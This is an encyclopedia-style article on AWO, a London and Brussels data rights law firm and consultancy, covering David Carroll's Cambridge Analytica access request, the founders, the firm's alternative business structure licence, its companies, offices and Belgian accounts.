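# AWO, the data rights agency: founding, founders, structure and offices in London and Brussels

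## Data rights and the gap AWO was founded to fill

AWO is a law firm and policy consultancy with offices in London and Brussels. It works on data protection, the regulation of online platforms and artificial intelligence. Its clients are non-governmental organisations, individuals and corporations, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Information Law* (2025), a directory of law firms. The description "data rights agency" comes from *Introducing a new data rights agency*, the launch announcement by Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that helped fund AWO's start.

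Data rights are people's legal rights over information about them, such as the rights to see it, correct it, have it erased and object to its use. In Europe they come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since May 2018 and that the UK kept in amended form after Brexit.

People usually use the right of access first, since they can hardly contest what a company holds on them without knowing what it is. In a subject access request, a person formally demands the data an organisation holds on them, along with its purposes, the recipients and whatever the organisation knows about the source. The organisation normally has a month to answer and cannot charge. The right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten", is narrower than that name suggests. It applies when, for instance, the organisation no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn consent,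 but it does not override free expression or legal duties to keep records. The right to object lets a person tell an organisation to stop using their data in a particular way. The organisation can sometimes continue if it shows compelling grounds, but it must stop using the data for direct marketing.

People make these demands directly to the organisation, either themselves or through someone they have authorised. If it refuses or stalls, they can complain for free to a regulator, which in the UK was for many years called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The regulator can investigate, order the organisation to comply and fine it, but it decides how far to take each complaint and cannot award the complainant money. People can also go to court, whether or not they have complained first. A judge can order compliance and award compensation if a breach has caused financial loss or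 distress. The only other way to get compensation is through a settlement. The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them. Some EU countries, but not the UK, let such bodies act without any individual's mandate.

### David Carroll's request

Between 2017 and 2019, David Carroll, a professor of media design in New York, tried nearly all of these routes against the companies behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that profiled voters. He used the GDPR's British predecessor, the Data Protection Act 1998, which contained a similar right of access but let organisations charge a small fee.

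On 10 January 2017 Carroll filled in a form on Cambridge Analytica's website to find out whether the group held data on him, on what legal basis, and "for each data point, full information as to its source", according to the High Court judge (Norris (2019), in *Green v Group Ltd & Ors*). He paid £10 and proved his identity to SCL Elections Ltd, the group's main trading company. On 27 March he received a spreadsheet. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Enforcement Notice* (2018), the spreadsheet gave his name, address, date of birth, voter ID and election records from 2000 to 2014. A section headed "Models" rated from 1 to 10 how much he appeared to care about ten issues, including gun rights and immigration, and estimated his partisanship and his likelihood of voting in 2016. The company said little about the sources of this data beyond mentioning "reputable data vendors"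 and research partners.

Carroll thought the answer incomplete. His solicitors wrote to the group threatening a claim for compensation, and he complained to the ICO, which sent the company a list of questions on 12 September 2017. The company answered none of them and replied that Carroll, as neither a citizen nor a resident of the UK, had no more right to ask than "a member of the Taliban sitting in a cave" in Afghanistan. After the ICO explained why he did have that right, the company wrote that it did not "expect to be further harassed". The company was wrong about the law. A note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *ICO prosecutes Cambridge Analytica parent company* (2019), points out that people outside the UK have the same rights against a UK company that controls their data as people in the UK do.

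Carroll's solicitor was Ravi Naik, later AWO's legal director. On 16 March 2018 Carroll issued a court claim for a full answer to his request and applied for early disclosure of documents showing how the companies had profiled him. That same month a whistleblower publicly alleged that Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data, and the group's clients left. Carroll accepts that his own data did not come from Facebook. The ICO raided the offices on 23 March and took the servers. On 3 May a judge put the companies into administration, an insolvency procedure in which outside practitioners run a failing company for the benefit of its creditors. This automatically froze Carroll's claim.

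The ICO issued its enforcement notice the next day. It reasoned that SCL Elections must hold more data on Carroll, because the company could not have produced the scores in the "Models" part without it. It gave the company 30 days to supply copies, in an intelligible form, of everything it held on him and to describe the data, the purposes, the recipients and the sources. The ICO also explained that the failure mattered because Carroll could not correct the data without knowing what the company held. Ignoring the notice was a criminal offence.

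The administrators neither complied nor appealed. On 3 October the company pleaded not guilty, according to AFP (2019). Part of its defence was that the ICO had the servers. The prosecution replied that the company could have asked the ICO for Carroll's data but never had. The company changed its plea on 9 January 2019 at Hendon Magistrates' Court in London. The Register's *Cambridge Analytica sister firm pleads guilty, fined £21k* (2019) reported that the district judge found "a wilful disregard of the enforcement notice" and imposed a £15,000 fine, £6,000 in costs and a £170 surcharge. A fine was the only penalty available to him. None of the £21,170 was for Carroll, and because the company was insolvent, the whole sum became one of its unsecured debts.

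That left the insolvency court, where the administrators were asking to become the companies' liquidators. Carroll accused them of bias and incompetence and asked for the Official Receiver, a state official, to take over instead. Naik's third witness statement in support ran to 75 paragraphs with 900 pages of exhibits. On 17 April 2019 Norris appointed the administrators anyway. He held that their job was to recover money for the creditors as a whole, and that they could properly decline to search 700 terabytes for the origin of perhaps 5,000 items about one man. Only Carroll's interest as a creditor counted, not his academic curiosity or his campaign about the use of data. Norris also found no evidence that taking the fine had cost the creditors more than obeying the notice would have. He agreed that there was a strong case for an independent investigation of how Cambridge Analytica used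 personal data, but he thought regulators and Parliament should carry it out at public expense.

The judge, Norris, criticised the administrators for withholding some documents but found that bias had not been proven. Carroll wrongly told his supporters that Norris had found bias, but not enough of it.

Carroll never got the full answer. Companies House records show that Cambridge Analytica (UK) Limited was dissolved on 30 January 2026 (*Filing history for CAMBRIDGE ANALYTICA(UK) LIMITED*) and that the group's holding company, SCL Group Limited, was dissolved on 31 January (*Company Overview for SCL GROUP LIMITED*).

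### What it took to press the claim

The request cost £10 and needed no lawyer. The complaint to the regulator, which led to the enforcement notice and the conviction, did not formally require one either. But the notice came almost sixteen months after the request, and one day after the company's own directors had stopped running it.

Going to court required much more. Two leading barristers and two juniors finalised the March 2018 claim. In the insolvency, the administrators would not count Carroll's claims against SCL Group, because it was only a holding company, or against Cambridge Analytica (UK), because it was dormant, so it mattered a good deal which company a claimant chose. *Take Back Our Voter Data* (Carroll, 2017), his crowdfunding appeal, raised £46,526 from 1,175 pledges. Most of that was meant to protect him from the English rule that the loser generally pays the winner's legal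 costs. His own lawyers did most of their work for free. The highest value anyone put on his claim was £20,000, less than half of the fund, so suing would not have made sense on purely financial grounds.

Naik drew the same lesson in Carroll and Hendrix's *Data Rights in the Age of AI* (2024), a conversation between lawyer and former client. He said cases like Carroll's were so rare because of the direct cost of bringing an action, and that testing new law against new technology also takes a willingness to take risks. He thought regulators did not fill the gap, since they have limited resources and technical understanding, and large companies can bog them down in procedure. Naik makes his living from such cases, so he has an interest in saying this, but the record of Carroll's complaint fits his account reasonably well.

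### Luminate's diagnosis and AWO's mission

Luminate wrote that the Cambridge Analytica scandal did not much surprise people who had worried for years about digital technology and democracy. Fewer people, it said, had understood how vigorously some of the bigger technology companies would defend their practices. In Luminate's account, this resistance had helped produce a complicated, ad hoc collection of laws, made through litigation, regulation and new codes of practice, "to the advantage of those with the deepest pockets".

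The announcement cites no cases or figures for this, but the mechanism can be inferred. The GDPR contains many general terms that need interpreting, such as "compelling" grounds for overriding an objection, and courts can interpret them only in the disputes that reach them. A company with a large legal budget can settle with claimants whose cases look dangerous, fight the ones it expects to win, and take part in every consultation on a new code. An individual claimant appears only once. Over time, the accepted interpretation shifts in favour of the companies that take part repeatedly.

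Carroll's case only partly illustrates this. SCL Elections did resist, and rudely, but he was finally defeated because the company had no money. In Carroll and Hendrix, he said that the Cambridge Analytica companies were relatively small and easy to unwind, whereas OpenAI, then facing a GDPR complaint over access and accuracy, could hardly escape in the same way. His experience therefore supports the part of the diagnosis about the burden on an individual of enforcing a right, but Luminate's readers had to take its word that big companies had bent the law itself.

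AWO's mission covers each of the places where Luminate thought the law was taking shape. In the courts, AWO would bring claims for individuals, claims over the mass misuse of data, and public law challenges, in which a court reviews whether a government policy is lawful. It would also advise organisations on complying with data protection law and research public policy on surveillance technology, online content, artificial intelligence and the use of data in elections. It planned to offer affordable advice to non-profits, democratic institutions and social impact organisations.

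Luminate argued that compliance work could help AWO stand up to powerful companies. A client that adopts the highest standard of data protection shows that the standard is workable, and with enough clients with wide reach, Luminate reasoned, AWO could raise expectations across whole sectors. The argument has some merit, because a company that tells a court it cannot honour a right is in a weaker position if its competitors already do.

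### Taking the cases that come

Luminate already funded strategic litigation, meaning court cases chosen mainly to change law or practice beyond the claimant's own situation. It said AWO would instead offer a service directly to people who felt they might have a case and help them find out what protection the law gave them. AWO would not pick cases for their value to a campaign or their chance of changing the law. Luminate hoped that many firms would copy the model and that it could pay for itself.

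A campaigning organisation with money for two cases a year has to turn away someone whose facts are messy or whose point of law is already settled, however badly a company has treated them. A firm that serves clients can take that person on, and can count it a success if the company hands over the data after one stiff letter. This does less for other people, because a settlement creates no precedent and the next person with the same complaint has to start again. Carroll's figures also show that a single data claim may be worth far less than the risk of bringing it, so even a firm willing to take such clients can help only those whose cases somebody can afford to run.

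Strategic litigation largely solves the problem of funding, because the funder is paying for a precedent and doesn't need damages to cover the bill. Campaigners can also wait for the claimant with the clearest facts. But a defeat in a higher court also binds people who never agreed to take that risk, and the claimant may want to accept an offer when the campaign needs a judgment. Judges also notice when a claim is part of a campaign. Norris remarked that so much "legal firepower" suggested more than a claim for modest compensation, quoted the crowdfunding page back to Carroll, and then gave the campaign no weight.

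It is hard to say whether Carroll's case was an ordinary client's case or a strategic one. He began by asking for his own file and ended up fighting for what he called "a legal principle", and Naik has since called it a test case. AWO does not keep the two kinds apart. In the profile it supplied for Chambers' *Office Profile*, it advertises its expertise in "strategic challenges that enforce and advance data rights" and lists the Cambridge Analytica litigation among them. Luminate, which drew the distinction, also hoped that ordinary clients' cases would open the way for strategic ones. The distinction is about whom AWO accepts as clients, and it holds only as long as AWO has the lawyers and money to take people whose cases will change nothing for anyone else.

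## The founders and the path to launch, 2018 to 2020

Four people led AWO in its early years: legal director Ravi Naik, managing director Eric Kind, strategy director Ben Hayes and public policy director Mathias Vermeulen. Naik, David Carroll's solicitor, came from litigation. The other three had worked on surveillance and counter-terrorism as campaigners, researchers or advisers.

### From talks to launch

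Luminate began talking to "the team now constituted as AWO" about two years before the launch, following the Guardian's reporting on Cambridge Analytica in March 2018. They discussed what it would take to start a law firm and consultancy with people's rights as its core mission. Luminate then paid a consultant, whom it does not name, to lead the development of the business model. This was difficult because a claim like Carroll's could be worth less than the risk of bringing it. Luminate then gave the team a grant to establish itself. AWO worked unannounced for about six months while it built a client base, and then launched publicly.

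Luminate's post is undated, so spring 2020 is a best guess for the launch. The post puts the launch two years after the Guardian's reporting, which means March 2020 at the earliest if the interval is exact. It also mentions an unannounced period of six months. Companies House lists Naik as a director of HNK Legal Limited, AWO's British company, from 7 October 2019, and if the six months began then, they ended in April 2020. D&AD, a British design and advertising association, credited AWO's posters in its 2020 awards. The estimate could be out by some months, because both of Luminate's intervals are round numbers and the unannounced period may not have started when Naik became a director.

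The size of the grant is unknown too. Luminate's funding record for AWO has a single entry, "HNK Legal 2019", under "Data & Digital Rights". It classes AWO as a for-profit organisation and gives no amount. Luminate probably has a general policy of not publishing amounts for such organisations. Its grants database, last updated in September 2024, also has the note "For-profit figures not reported" against its funding for Avalanche, which builds organising tools for campaigns and companies. Avalanche's money came under an agreement for future equity, which gives the investor a right to shares later. Luminate calls AWO's money a grant, which normally brings the funder neither shares nor repayment. Without the figure, outsiders can't tell how much of AWO's first year Luminate paid for.

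### Four careers

Naik brought experience in court. According to Aspen Digital's speaker biography, *Ravi Naik*, he has litigated at every level, including the UK Supreme Court and the European courts, and has brought cases against Cambridge Analytica, Facebook, Google and the online advertising industry. He also practises public law, which AWO needed for its planned challenges to government policy. The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, named him its Human Rights Lawyer of the Year for 2018–2019, around the time of the talks with Luminate. Chambers and Partners' *About Ravi Naik* mentions his appearances in two Netflix documentaries, *The Great Hack* and *Coded Bias*, and describes him as the "legal driving force" in the litigation against Cambridge Analytica. The judgment in the company's insolvency confirms that he did a great deal of the work, so the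 claim doesn't rest only on a lawyer's profile, which tends to flatter.

Kind had made his career under the name Eric King, which about:intel, a European website on surveillance and intelligence, lists as his former name. He took a law degree at the London School of Economics and became deputy director of Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against unlawful surveillance. He held that post for five years according to about:intel, or six according to New America's *Eric King*. His author biography on the news site openDemocracy, also titled *Eric King*, credits his campaign there with new export controls on surveillance technology, which more than 50 countries adopted in 2013. He then directed Don't Spy On Us, a coalition of British NGOs that campaigned for changes to surveillance law after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents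 about intelligence agencies' mass interception of communications.

In November 2017 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the British intelligence agencies, offered him the post of Head of Investigations, subject to the highest level of security clearance. He would have led its investigations into the agencies he had been suing. Computer Weekly's *Home Office vetoes privacy campaigner from senior post in surveillance watchdog* reported the veto under his former name, and a High Court judgment gives the details (Jay (2021), in *Kind, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State*).

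On his vetting form, Kind disclosed that between about 2011 and 2013 he had worked with WikiLeaks on the SpyFiles, a release of documents about companies that sold surveillance technology to repressive states. He wrote that he had since cut ties with the group and its founder, Julian Assange, because of their "extreme views" and because Assange had failed to face the criminal charges against him. He had also helped journalists analyse Snowden's material. In a four-hour interview, he volunteered that he had once used a false company name to get invited to arms fairs, though he went in on his own passport.

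The vetting officer recommended clearance, writing that Kind's civil liberties background was "precisely the reason he has been employed". The Security Service (MI5) then sent "strong reservations", including a fear that Kind might be seeking secret information to disclose it. The Home Office refused clearance in September 2018. It told Kind it did not think he had been dishonest, interviewed his remaining referees, and refused again on 28 November.

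Kind went to court and won in part in March 2021, about a year after AWO's launch. Jay held that the refusal was not irrational and did not engage Kind's right to private life, but that the procedure was unfair. The officials had made up their minds before reconsidering the case, in a process "designed to appear to tick the boxes", and they should have given Kind the gist of MI5's concerns so that he could answer them. The court did not decide that he should have had the job.

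These dates do not fit easily with Luminate's. If the talks began in the spring or summer of 2018, Kind had by then accepted a government post and was waiting for his clearance. He may have joined the talks late or kept both options open, and Luminate's phrase "the team now constituted as AWO" is consistent with either. He became a director of HNK Legal on 30 July 2019, eight months after the second refusal. If the Home Office had cleared him, AWO would presumably have needed a different managing director.

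Hayes knew how to write data protection rules for organisations whose work puts people at unusual risk. According to the profile *Meet, Ben Hayes*, he was a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, where he worked on its policy on biometrics (fingerprints, iris scans and other bodily identifiers), and before that he did similar work for the UN Refugee Agency. People who need food or shelter can hardly refuse a fingerprint scan, so asking for their consent gives them little protection. International bodies like these also generally follow their own data protection rules instead of the GDPR, so they need people who can draft them.

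Hayes had also spent about 20 years researching security and human rights with bodies such as the Transnational Institute and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. His subjects included the side effects of laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, which lead some banks to drop whole groups of customers they consider risky. Banks make these decisions by screening people's records, so the problem involves data as well as finance.

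Vermeulen began his career in Geneva, with the UN's human rights office and the International Commission of Jurists. He then advised Martin Scheinin, the UN special rapporteur (an independent investigator) on human rights in counter-terrorism. *Mathias Vermeulen*, a biography from CPDP, a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, describes him as Scheinin's lead investigator. From 2014 to 2019 he was digital policy adviser to Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament. During those years he also finished a doctorate in European privacy law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

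He later advised the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, on ways for independent researchers to get data from online platforms and audit them. Platforms can cite data protection law to refuse this access. Vermeulen's essay *The Keys to the Kingdom*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, looks for ways to overcome concerns about the GDPR and open the data to researchers. He was working on a different area of data rights from Naik, whose clients mostly wanted companies to account for the clients' own data.

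### Who founded AWO?

Luminate's funding record describes AWO as "Formerly HNK". Luminate does not explain the letters, but they match the surnames Hayes, Naik and Kind, in that order, and it is hard to think of another explanation. D&AD's *A.W.O*, the 2020 awards entry for the agency's posters, credits the same three on the client's side, with their titles, and leaves out Vermeulen. This is weaker evidence than the initials, because design awards credit the people who worked on a project and Vermeulen may have had nothing to do with the posters.

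Vermeulen's recent biographies nonetheless call him a founder. CPDP and the EU's data protection authority, in European Data Protection Supervisor's *Mathias Vermeulen*, both introduce him as "a co-founder and director". Speakers usually supply such texts themselves. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Mathias Vermeulen*, written when AWO was still "a new data rights agency", gives his title as public policy director and does not mention founding. He first appears in the British register as a director on 1 January 2022, well over a year after the launch.

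That last date does not establish who founded AWO. Directors hold a legal office. They run the company, owe it legal duties and must appear on the public register, and they can join or leave the board at any time. British company law has no such definition of "founder". Someone can think up a firm, find the money and bring in the first clients without ever sitting on its board, and a director appointed on the first day may have had no part in the idea. The list of directors also does not show who owned shares or who met Luminate in 2018.

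Naik joined the board ten weeks after Hayes and Kind, yet Chambers and Partners calls him AWO's "founding partner", and few people would dispute that. Naik and Vermeulen, the two men these profiles call founders, are the two who were not on the board at the end of July 2019.

| | Director of HNK Legal from | Evidence that he was a founder |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Hayes | 30 July 2019 | Apparently the H in HNK; credited by D&AD |
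| Eric Kind | 30 July 2019 | Apparently the K in HNK; credited by D&AD |
| Ravi Naik | 7 October 2019 | Apparently the N in HNK; "founding partner" in Chambers and Partners |
| Mathias Vermeulen | 1 January 2022 | "Co-founder" in EDPS and CPDP |

The evidence that Hayes, Naik and Kind were founders is strong. Whether Vermeulen was one depends on whether founding means setting up HNK in 2019 or launching the agency under its new name in 2020. He was probably not one of the people behind HNK, since its initials match only the other three surnames. But the agency launched in 2020 was also meant to do public policy work, which was his field, and if he built up that side from the beginning, he could fairly call himself a co-founder of AWO. His job in the European Parliament ended in 2019, so he could have joined before the agency was announced. It is unclear whether he did, or whether he had any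 part in the talks with Luminate.

### The name

AWO stands for "All Watched Over", from the title of a 1967 poem by the American writer Richard Brautigan, *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*. The speaker looks forward to a world in which animals and computers live in harmony and machines look after people, who no longer have to work. Readers have never agreed on whether Brautigan was sincere. "Watched over" can mean cared for or kept under surveillance, and the poem supports both readings.

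The design studio Accept & Proceed created AWO's name and developed the brand with the poet Tom Sharp, according to Creative Boom's *The UK's first 'data rights agency' has branding inspired by a poem*. Sharp told Creative Boom that the poem "perfectly embodies the complexity of AWO's mission" because it captures both good and bad uses of data. The studio linked the name to AWO's aim to "defend and extend human rights". The founders plausibly saw the name the same way, since they accepted it, but their view is known only through these designers, who were also promoting their own work.

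D&AD describes the name as a "redacted version" of the title, and the logo repeats the redaction in the spaces between its letters. The name keeps the watching but drops the machines and their loving grace, which is apt whether or not anyone planned it. Kind had worked on leaked intelligence files and Naik had spent two years trying to get a full answer from Cambridge Analytica, so both knew what it was like to be given part of a document.

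The change of name also dropped what appear to be the founders' initials, HNK, which followed the tradition of naming law firms after their partners. David Johnston, the studio's founder, told Creative Boom that the legal world expects newcomers to fit in with its conventions before they change anything, and he gave business names made of letters as an example. AWO looks like one of those names, but its letters do not refer to anyone in particular.

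The designers also chose typefaces that reflected the agency's subject. Bennett reports in *Accept & Proceed and Tom Sharp's poetic identity for AWO* that they used Baskerville, an old book typeface familiar to lawyers, and the plainer Univers. They also made sure that neither font on AWO's website contained a tracker, which many type foundries now build into their fonts.

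## The companies, the legal licence and the offices

At least three companies operate under the name AWO, two British and one Belgian. One of the British companies holds a licence to practise law. A law firm and a consultancy can share the name because English law reserves only a small part of legal work for lawyers.

### What only an authorised firm may do

In England and Wales, the *Legal Services Act 2007* sets aside some work, called reserved legal activities, for people and firms that an approved regulator has authorised. AWO's regulator is the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which licenses and supervises solicitors and their firms. The SRA's guidance note *Firm authorisation* covers six of these activities. The two that matter most to AWO are speaking for a client in court and conducting litigation, which means issuing a claim, prosecuting or defending it, and doing related tasks.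 The other four are preparing certain property and court documents, preparing probate papers, administering oaths, and notarial work.

Almost everything else is open to anyone, with or without a law degree, though a few fields, such as immigration advice and claims management, have their own rules. A consultant may advise a charity on the GDPR, write its privacy policy, train its staff or lobby a ministry on its behalf. The work on David Carroll's case probably became reserved only when his lawyers issued the court claim in March 2018.

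A licensed firm can also do unreserved work, although its regulator may set conditions on which kinds. So the law did not require AWO's founders to keep the consultancy in a separate company. Clients may still care which company they hire, because an SRA-authorised firm must carry a set level of professional indemnity insurance, while a consultancy that the SRA does not supervise does not have to.

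### Why the founders needed a special licence

In an ordinary English law firm, every manager and owner is legally qualified. An alternative business structure (ABS) is a firm licensed to have non-lawyers in those roles. Under the Act, a firm falls into this category if a non-lawyer manages it or holds any shares or voting rights in it, however few. For a company, "manager" means a director. A firm also falls into the category if another organisation manages or partly owns it and non-lawyers control at least 10% of the votes in that organisation. An ABS needs a practising address in England or Wales and at least one manager who is an authorised lawyer. The mix of lawyers and non-lawyers can otherwise vary widely, and the SRA notes that non-lawyers own or run nearly all of some ABSs.

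An owner of such a firm who has no professional duties might pressure its lawyers. The Act therefore forbids non-lawyer owners, managers and employees to do anything that causes or substantially contributes to a breach of the firm's or its lawyers' professional duties. The regulator can demand documents from any of them and can fine the firm, its managers and its employees.

Every ABS must also fill two posts. The head of legal practice must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm keeps to the terms of its licence, that its lawyers follow their professional rules, and that the non-lawyers don't cause them to break those rules. The head of finance and administration has the same responsibility for the rules on accounts. Both must report breaches to the regulator as soon as reasonably practicable, including breaches by colleagues or the firm itself.

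According to the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, AWO got its licence, number 666285, on 8 January 2020. Ravi Naik is head of legal practice and Eric Kind is head of finance and administration. The Home Office had refused Kind security clearance for the second time little more than a year before AWO got its licence. The SRA, which applies a different test of character and suitability, accepted him as the person responsible for the firm's accounts.

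The licence covers five reserved activities, including probate. These are all the reserved activities the SRA can license, so the list is little guide to AWO's practice. Notarial work is also reserved, but notaries have a separate regulator.

The founders' professions explain why they needed ABS status. Companies House's *People for HNK LEGAL LIMITED (12128355)* lists Naik as a solicitor and Kind and Ben Hayes as researchers. Kind has a law degree, but that alone does not make someone an authorised lawyer. If Kind or Hayes sat on the firm's board or held even one share in it, it could not be an ordinary law firm.

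An ABS was the natural choice for founders who wanted to run a commercial law firm together when only one of them was a solicitor, though their reasons are not on record. Naik could have owned and run an ordinary firm alone and hired the other two, because employing non-lawyers does not turn a law firm into an ABS, but he would then have had all the formal control. An exemption in the Act lets charities and other non-commercial bodies do reserved work without a licence, but Luminate classes AWO as a for-profit organisation.

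Before it was licensed on 8 January 2020, AWO could sell advice but could not issue a claim for a client in its own name. If its six months of operating unannounced began when Naik joined the board in October 2019, it was only a consultancy for about half of that time.

The rules for the two compliance posts are changing. Legal Futures' *SRA “adding to confusion” around COLP/COFA changes* (COLP and COFA are the SRA's titles for the two compliance officers) reports on a reform that the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, approved in 2026. The reform bars managers who can take "unilateral" decisions from holding either post in firms with a turnover above £600,000 or more than £2 million of clients' money. Critics complain that the SRA has used "unilateral" in four senses. Naik and Kind share the board of HNK Legal with two other directors, so neither looks like a sole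 decision-maker, but the effect on AWO depends on its turnover and on who controls the licensed company.

### Which company holds the licence?

| Company | Number | Founded | Registered office | Declared business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNK Legal Limited | 12128355 | 30 July 2019 | Newton Abbot, Devon | Other business support services |
| HNK Litigation Limited | 12303177 | 7 November 2019 | Newton Abbot, Devon | Other business support services |
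| AWO Belgium | 0745.841.908 | 6 April 2020 | Square de Meeûs, Brussels | Other IT and computer services |

The SRA lists the licensed firm as HNK Litigation Ltd, trading as AWO, under company number 12128355. But Companies House lists that number for HNK Legal (*Company Overview for HNK LEGAL LIMITED (12128355)*) and lists HNK Litigation under 12303177 (*Company Overview for HNK LITIGATION LIMITED (12303177)*).

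The evidence is against a change of name, though that would be the simplest explanation. Companies House normally lists a company's former names on its overview page, as in *Company Overview for HKNA TRUSTEES LIMITED (03220029)*, which shows two for an unrelated company. The overview pages of the two HNK companies showed none in 2024. Luminate's funding record also has the entry "HNK Legal 2019", so the older company apparently had its present name from the start.

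A clerical slip seems more likely. The founders set up HNK Litigation two months before the SRA granted the licence, and its name suits a company intended to conduct litigation. Someone filling in the application could easily have copied the older company's number. The Act requires the SRA's register to hold each firm's name and places of business but does not itself mention company numbers, which is a small reason to trust the name over the number. HNK Litigation is probably the law firm and HNK Legal the consultancy or the parent company, but that is a guess. A client who wants the protection of a regulated firm would do well to check which company's name is on the contract.

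The other details in the table don't settle it. Both British companies declared the same catch-all line of business, and both have their registered office at Wessex House in Newton Abbot, Devon. HNK Legal's company secretary, Charlotte Titterton, also uses that address. The address is probably for official post, as the SRA lists AWO's practising address in London.

### Directors and owners

HNK Legal has four directors. Hayes, Kind and Naik have been directors since 2019, and the fourth, a company called Vermat, joined on 22 June 2022. Mathias Vermeulen became a director in his own name in January 2022 and resigned on 23 July that year.

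Vermat looks like Vermeulen's own company, although the list of officers does not show who owns it. The name combines the beginnings of "Vermeulen" and "Mathias", its address is in Antwerp, and he lives in Belgium. Companies House labels it a UK limited company, which must be a mistake, since its registration number has the Belgian format. Professionals in Belgium often work through a personal company that invoices for their work, and Vermeulen may have transferred his board seat to his and, in effect, stayed on the board.

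It also does not show who owns AWO. The SRA's entry records that the firm is neither a subsidiary of a listed company nor partly owned by one. An ABS automatically loses its authorisation if it goes 90 days without a non-lawyer manager or owner, so AWO needs at least one to keep its licence.

The SRA warns that a holding company without a licence counts as a non-lawyer even when solicitors own all of it, and that firms have lost their authorisation by adding one for tax reasons. If HNK Legal owns HNK Litigation, that alone would mean AWO needs an ABS licence. It is not known whether HNK Legal owns HNK Litigation, or who owns AWO Belgium.

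### London and Brussels

By the usual description, AWO's London office handles litigation and legal advice, and its Brussels office handles EU policy. London's role follows largely from the licence, which covers reserved legal work in England and Wales and requires an address there. Policy work is not reserved, so AWO can do it anywhere.

In practice, the London lawyers do a good deal of the policy work. Chambers and Partners' *AWO* (2025), a profile in a guide to UK law firms, names four of them: Naik, Alex Lawrence-Archer, Lucie Audibert and Cassie Roddy-Mullineaux. It adds that Lawrence-Archer was asked to give evidence to the House of Commons in 2023 on a data protection bill that the government later abandoned. Legal 500's *AWO*, an entry in another directory, says that Lawrence-Archer advises on reforms to British information and AI law and that Audibert takes instructions from EU policymakers.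 It describes the whole team's work as a "blend of legal services, consultancy, and public affairs advice".

The description fits the Brussels side better. *Nick Botton*, a biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes him as a senior associate at "a data rights agency with a base in Brussels". He works on privacy, digital advertising, platform regulation and competition, and previously worked at a public affairs consultancy and a think tank. Vermeulen, the public policy director, also lives in Belgium. In its *Record of processing activity* (2024), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) named AWO Belgium as its outside contractor, so the Belgian company signs contracts with EU bodies itself.

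The division between London and Brussels is clearer for court work than for policy. Nothing suggests that AWO's Brussels staff run court cases, but its London lawyers advise EU institutions. Esme Harrington, an associate, works on both EU and UK policy, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Esme Harrington*, which does not give her office.

The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020, three weeks after the SRA granted the licence and nine weeks before AWO Belgium was formed. Luminate's launch post does not give Brexit as a reason for setting up the Belgian company. AWO would have had good reason to open in Brussels even without Brexit, because it wanted to work on EU policy and its policy director lived in Belgium.

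Sources give two London addresses for AWO. The SRA and the 2025 Chambers and Partners profile list the Senna Building, Gorsuch Place, in Shoreditch. Chambers' undated *Office Profile* lists 2 John Street, near Holborn, which could be an older or a newer address. AWO Belgium published notices about its registered office in March 2022 and January 2024. The second probably recorded the move to Square de Meeûs 35, the address FRA gave for the company in April 2024.

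### Paris and Australia

Carroll and Hendrix introduced AWO in July 2024 as a consultancy with offices in London, Brussels and Paris. No address or French company confirms the Paris office, which may have been one employee working there or a short-lived plan. Every address in Lawstreet's *HNK Litigation Limited*, a directory page built on SRA data, is the same building in Shoreditch, although the page gives the firm's number of offices as four in one place and three in another.

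In July and August 2025, AWO (2025) advertised on the social network Bluesky to Australian organisations, especially those that work with children or vulnerable people. It offered a free half-hour "Data Privacy Health Check", a "Privacy Clinic" and briefings for executives on data risk. The posts gave booking links but no Australian address, and AWO could do all of this advisory work by video call from Europe. The advertisements stopped in early August and did not resume in the following three months. In late October AWO advertised for a senior manager to lead the "business development and delivery" of its compliance service, so it was still trying to expand that service.

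The evidence therefore supports two current offices, in London and Brussels.

### Staff and accounts

Only the Belgian company's finances are at all clear. Companyweb's *Information about Awo Belgium*, a page from a Belgian business database, gives these figures from its annual accounts, in euros:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 700,859 | 26,716 | 347,302 | 396,093 |
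| Profit or loss | 558,302 | 18,104 | −2,840 | 30,275 |
| Equity at year end | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,840 | 28,435 |

In Belgian accounts, gross margin is roughly what remains of a company's income after it has paid for goods and outside services, but before it pays its own employees. A consultancy that bills €1 million and pays €600,000 to freelancers reports a gross margin of €400,000, as does one that bills €450,000 and spends €50,000 on rent and software. AWO Belgium did not publish its turnover, so nobody can tell from these accounts how much it sold.

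The definition also makes the swings harder to interpret. Gross margin is calculated after deducting freelancers' fees but before deducting employees' salaries, so a company that replaces freelancers with employees raises its gross margin without winning new clients. A change in how AWO Belgium paid people is at least as plausible an explanation as a 96% loss of business in 2022 followed by thirteenfold growth in a year. Companyweb shows staff numbers for only two years, apparently 2023 and 2024, with the equivalent of three full-time employees in each. If AWO Belgium relied on freelancers or on AWO's British companies in 2022 and hired its own staff in 2023, that would account for much of the jump.

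In 2021, about 80% of the gross margin became profit, which is high for a consultancy and suggests that much of the work cost the company nothing. The partners may have taken profit instead of pay. The 2021 figures may also cover more than twelve months, since a new Belgian company can extend its first financial year and Companyweb shows no figures for 2020.

The company kept very little of its early profit. Its equity (what it owns minus what it owes) was €1,000 at the end of both 2021 and 2022, so it must have paid out all of the €18,104 it earned in 2022, presumably to the shareholders. It probably paid out the much larger profit of 2021 too. From 2023 the company kept its results, and its equity changed by exactly the same amounts.

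The small office's gross margin rose by a modest 14% from 2023 to 2024 and was still 43% below its 2021 level. These two years are the safest to compare because the number of employees was apparently the same in both.

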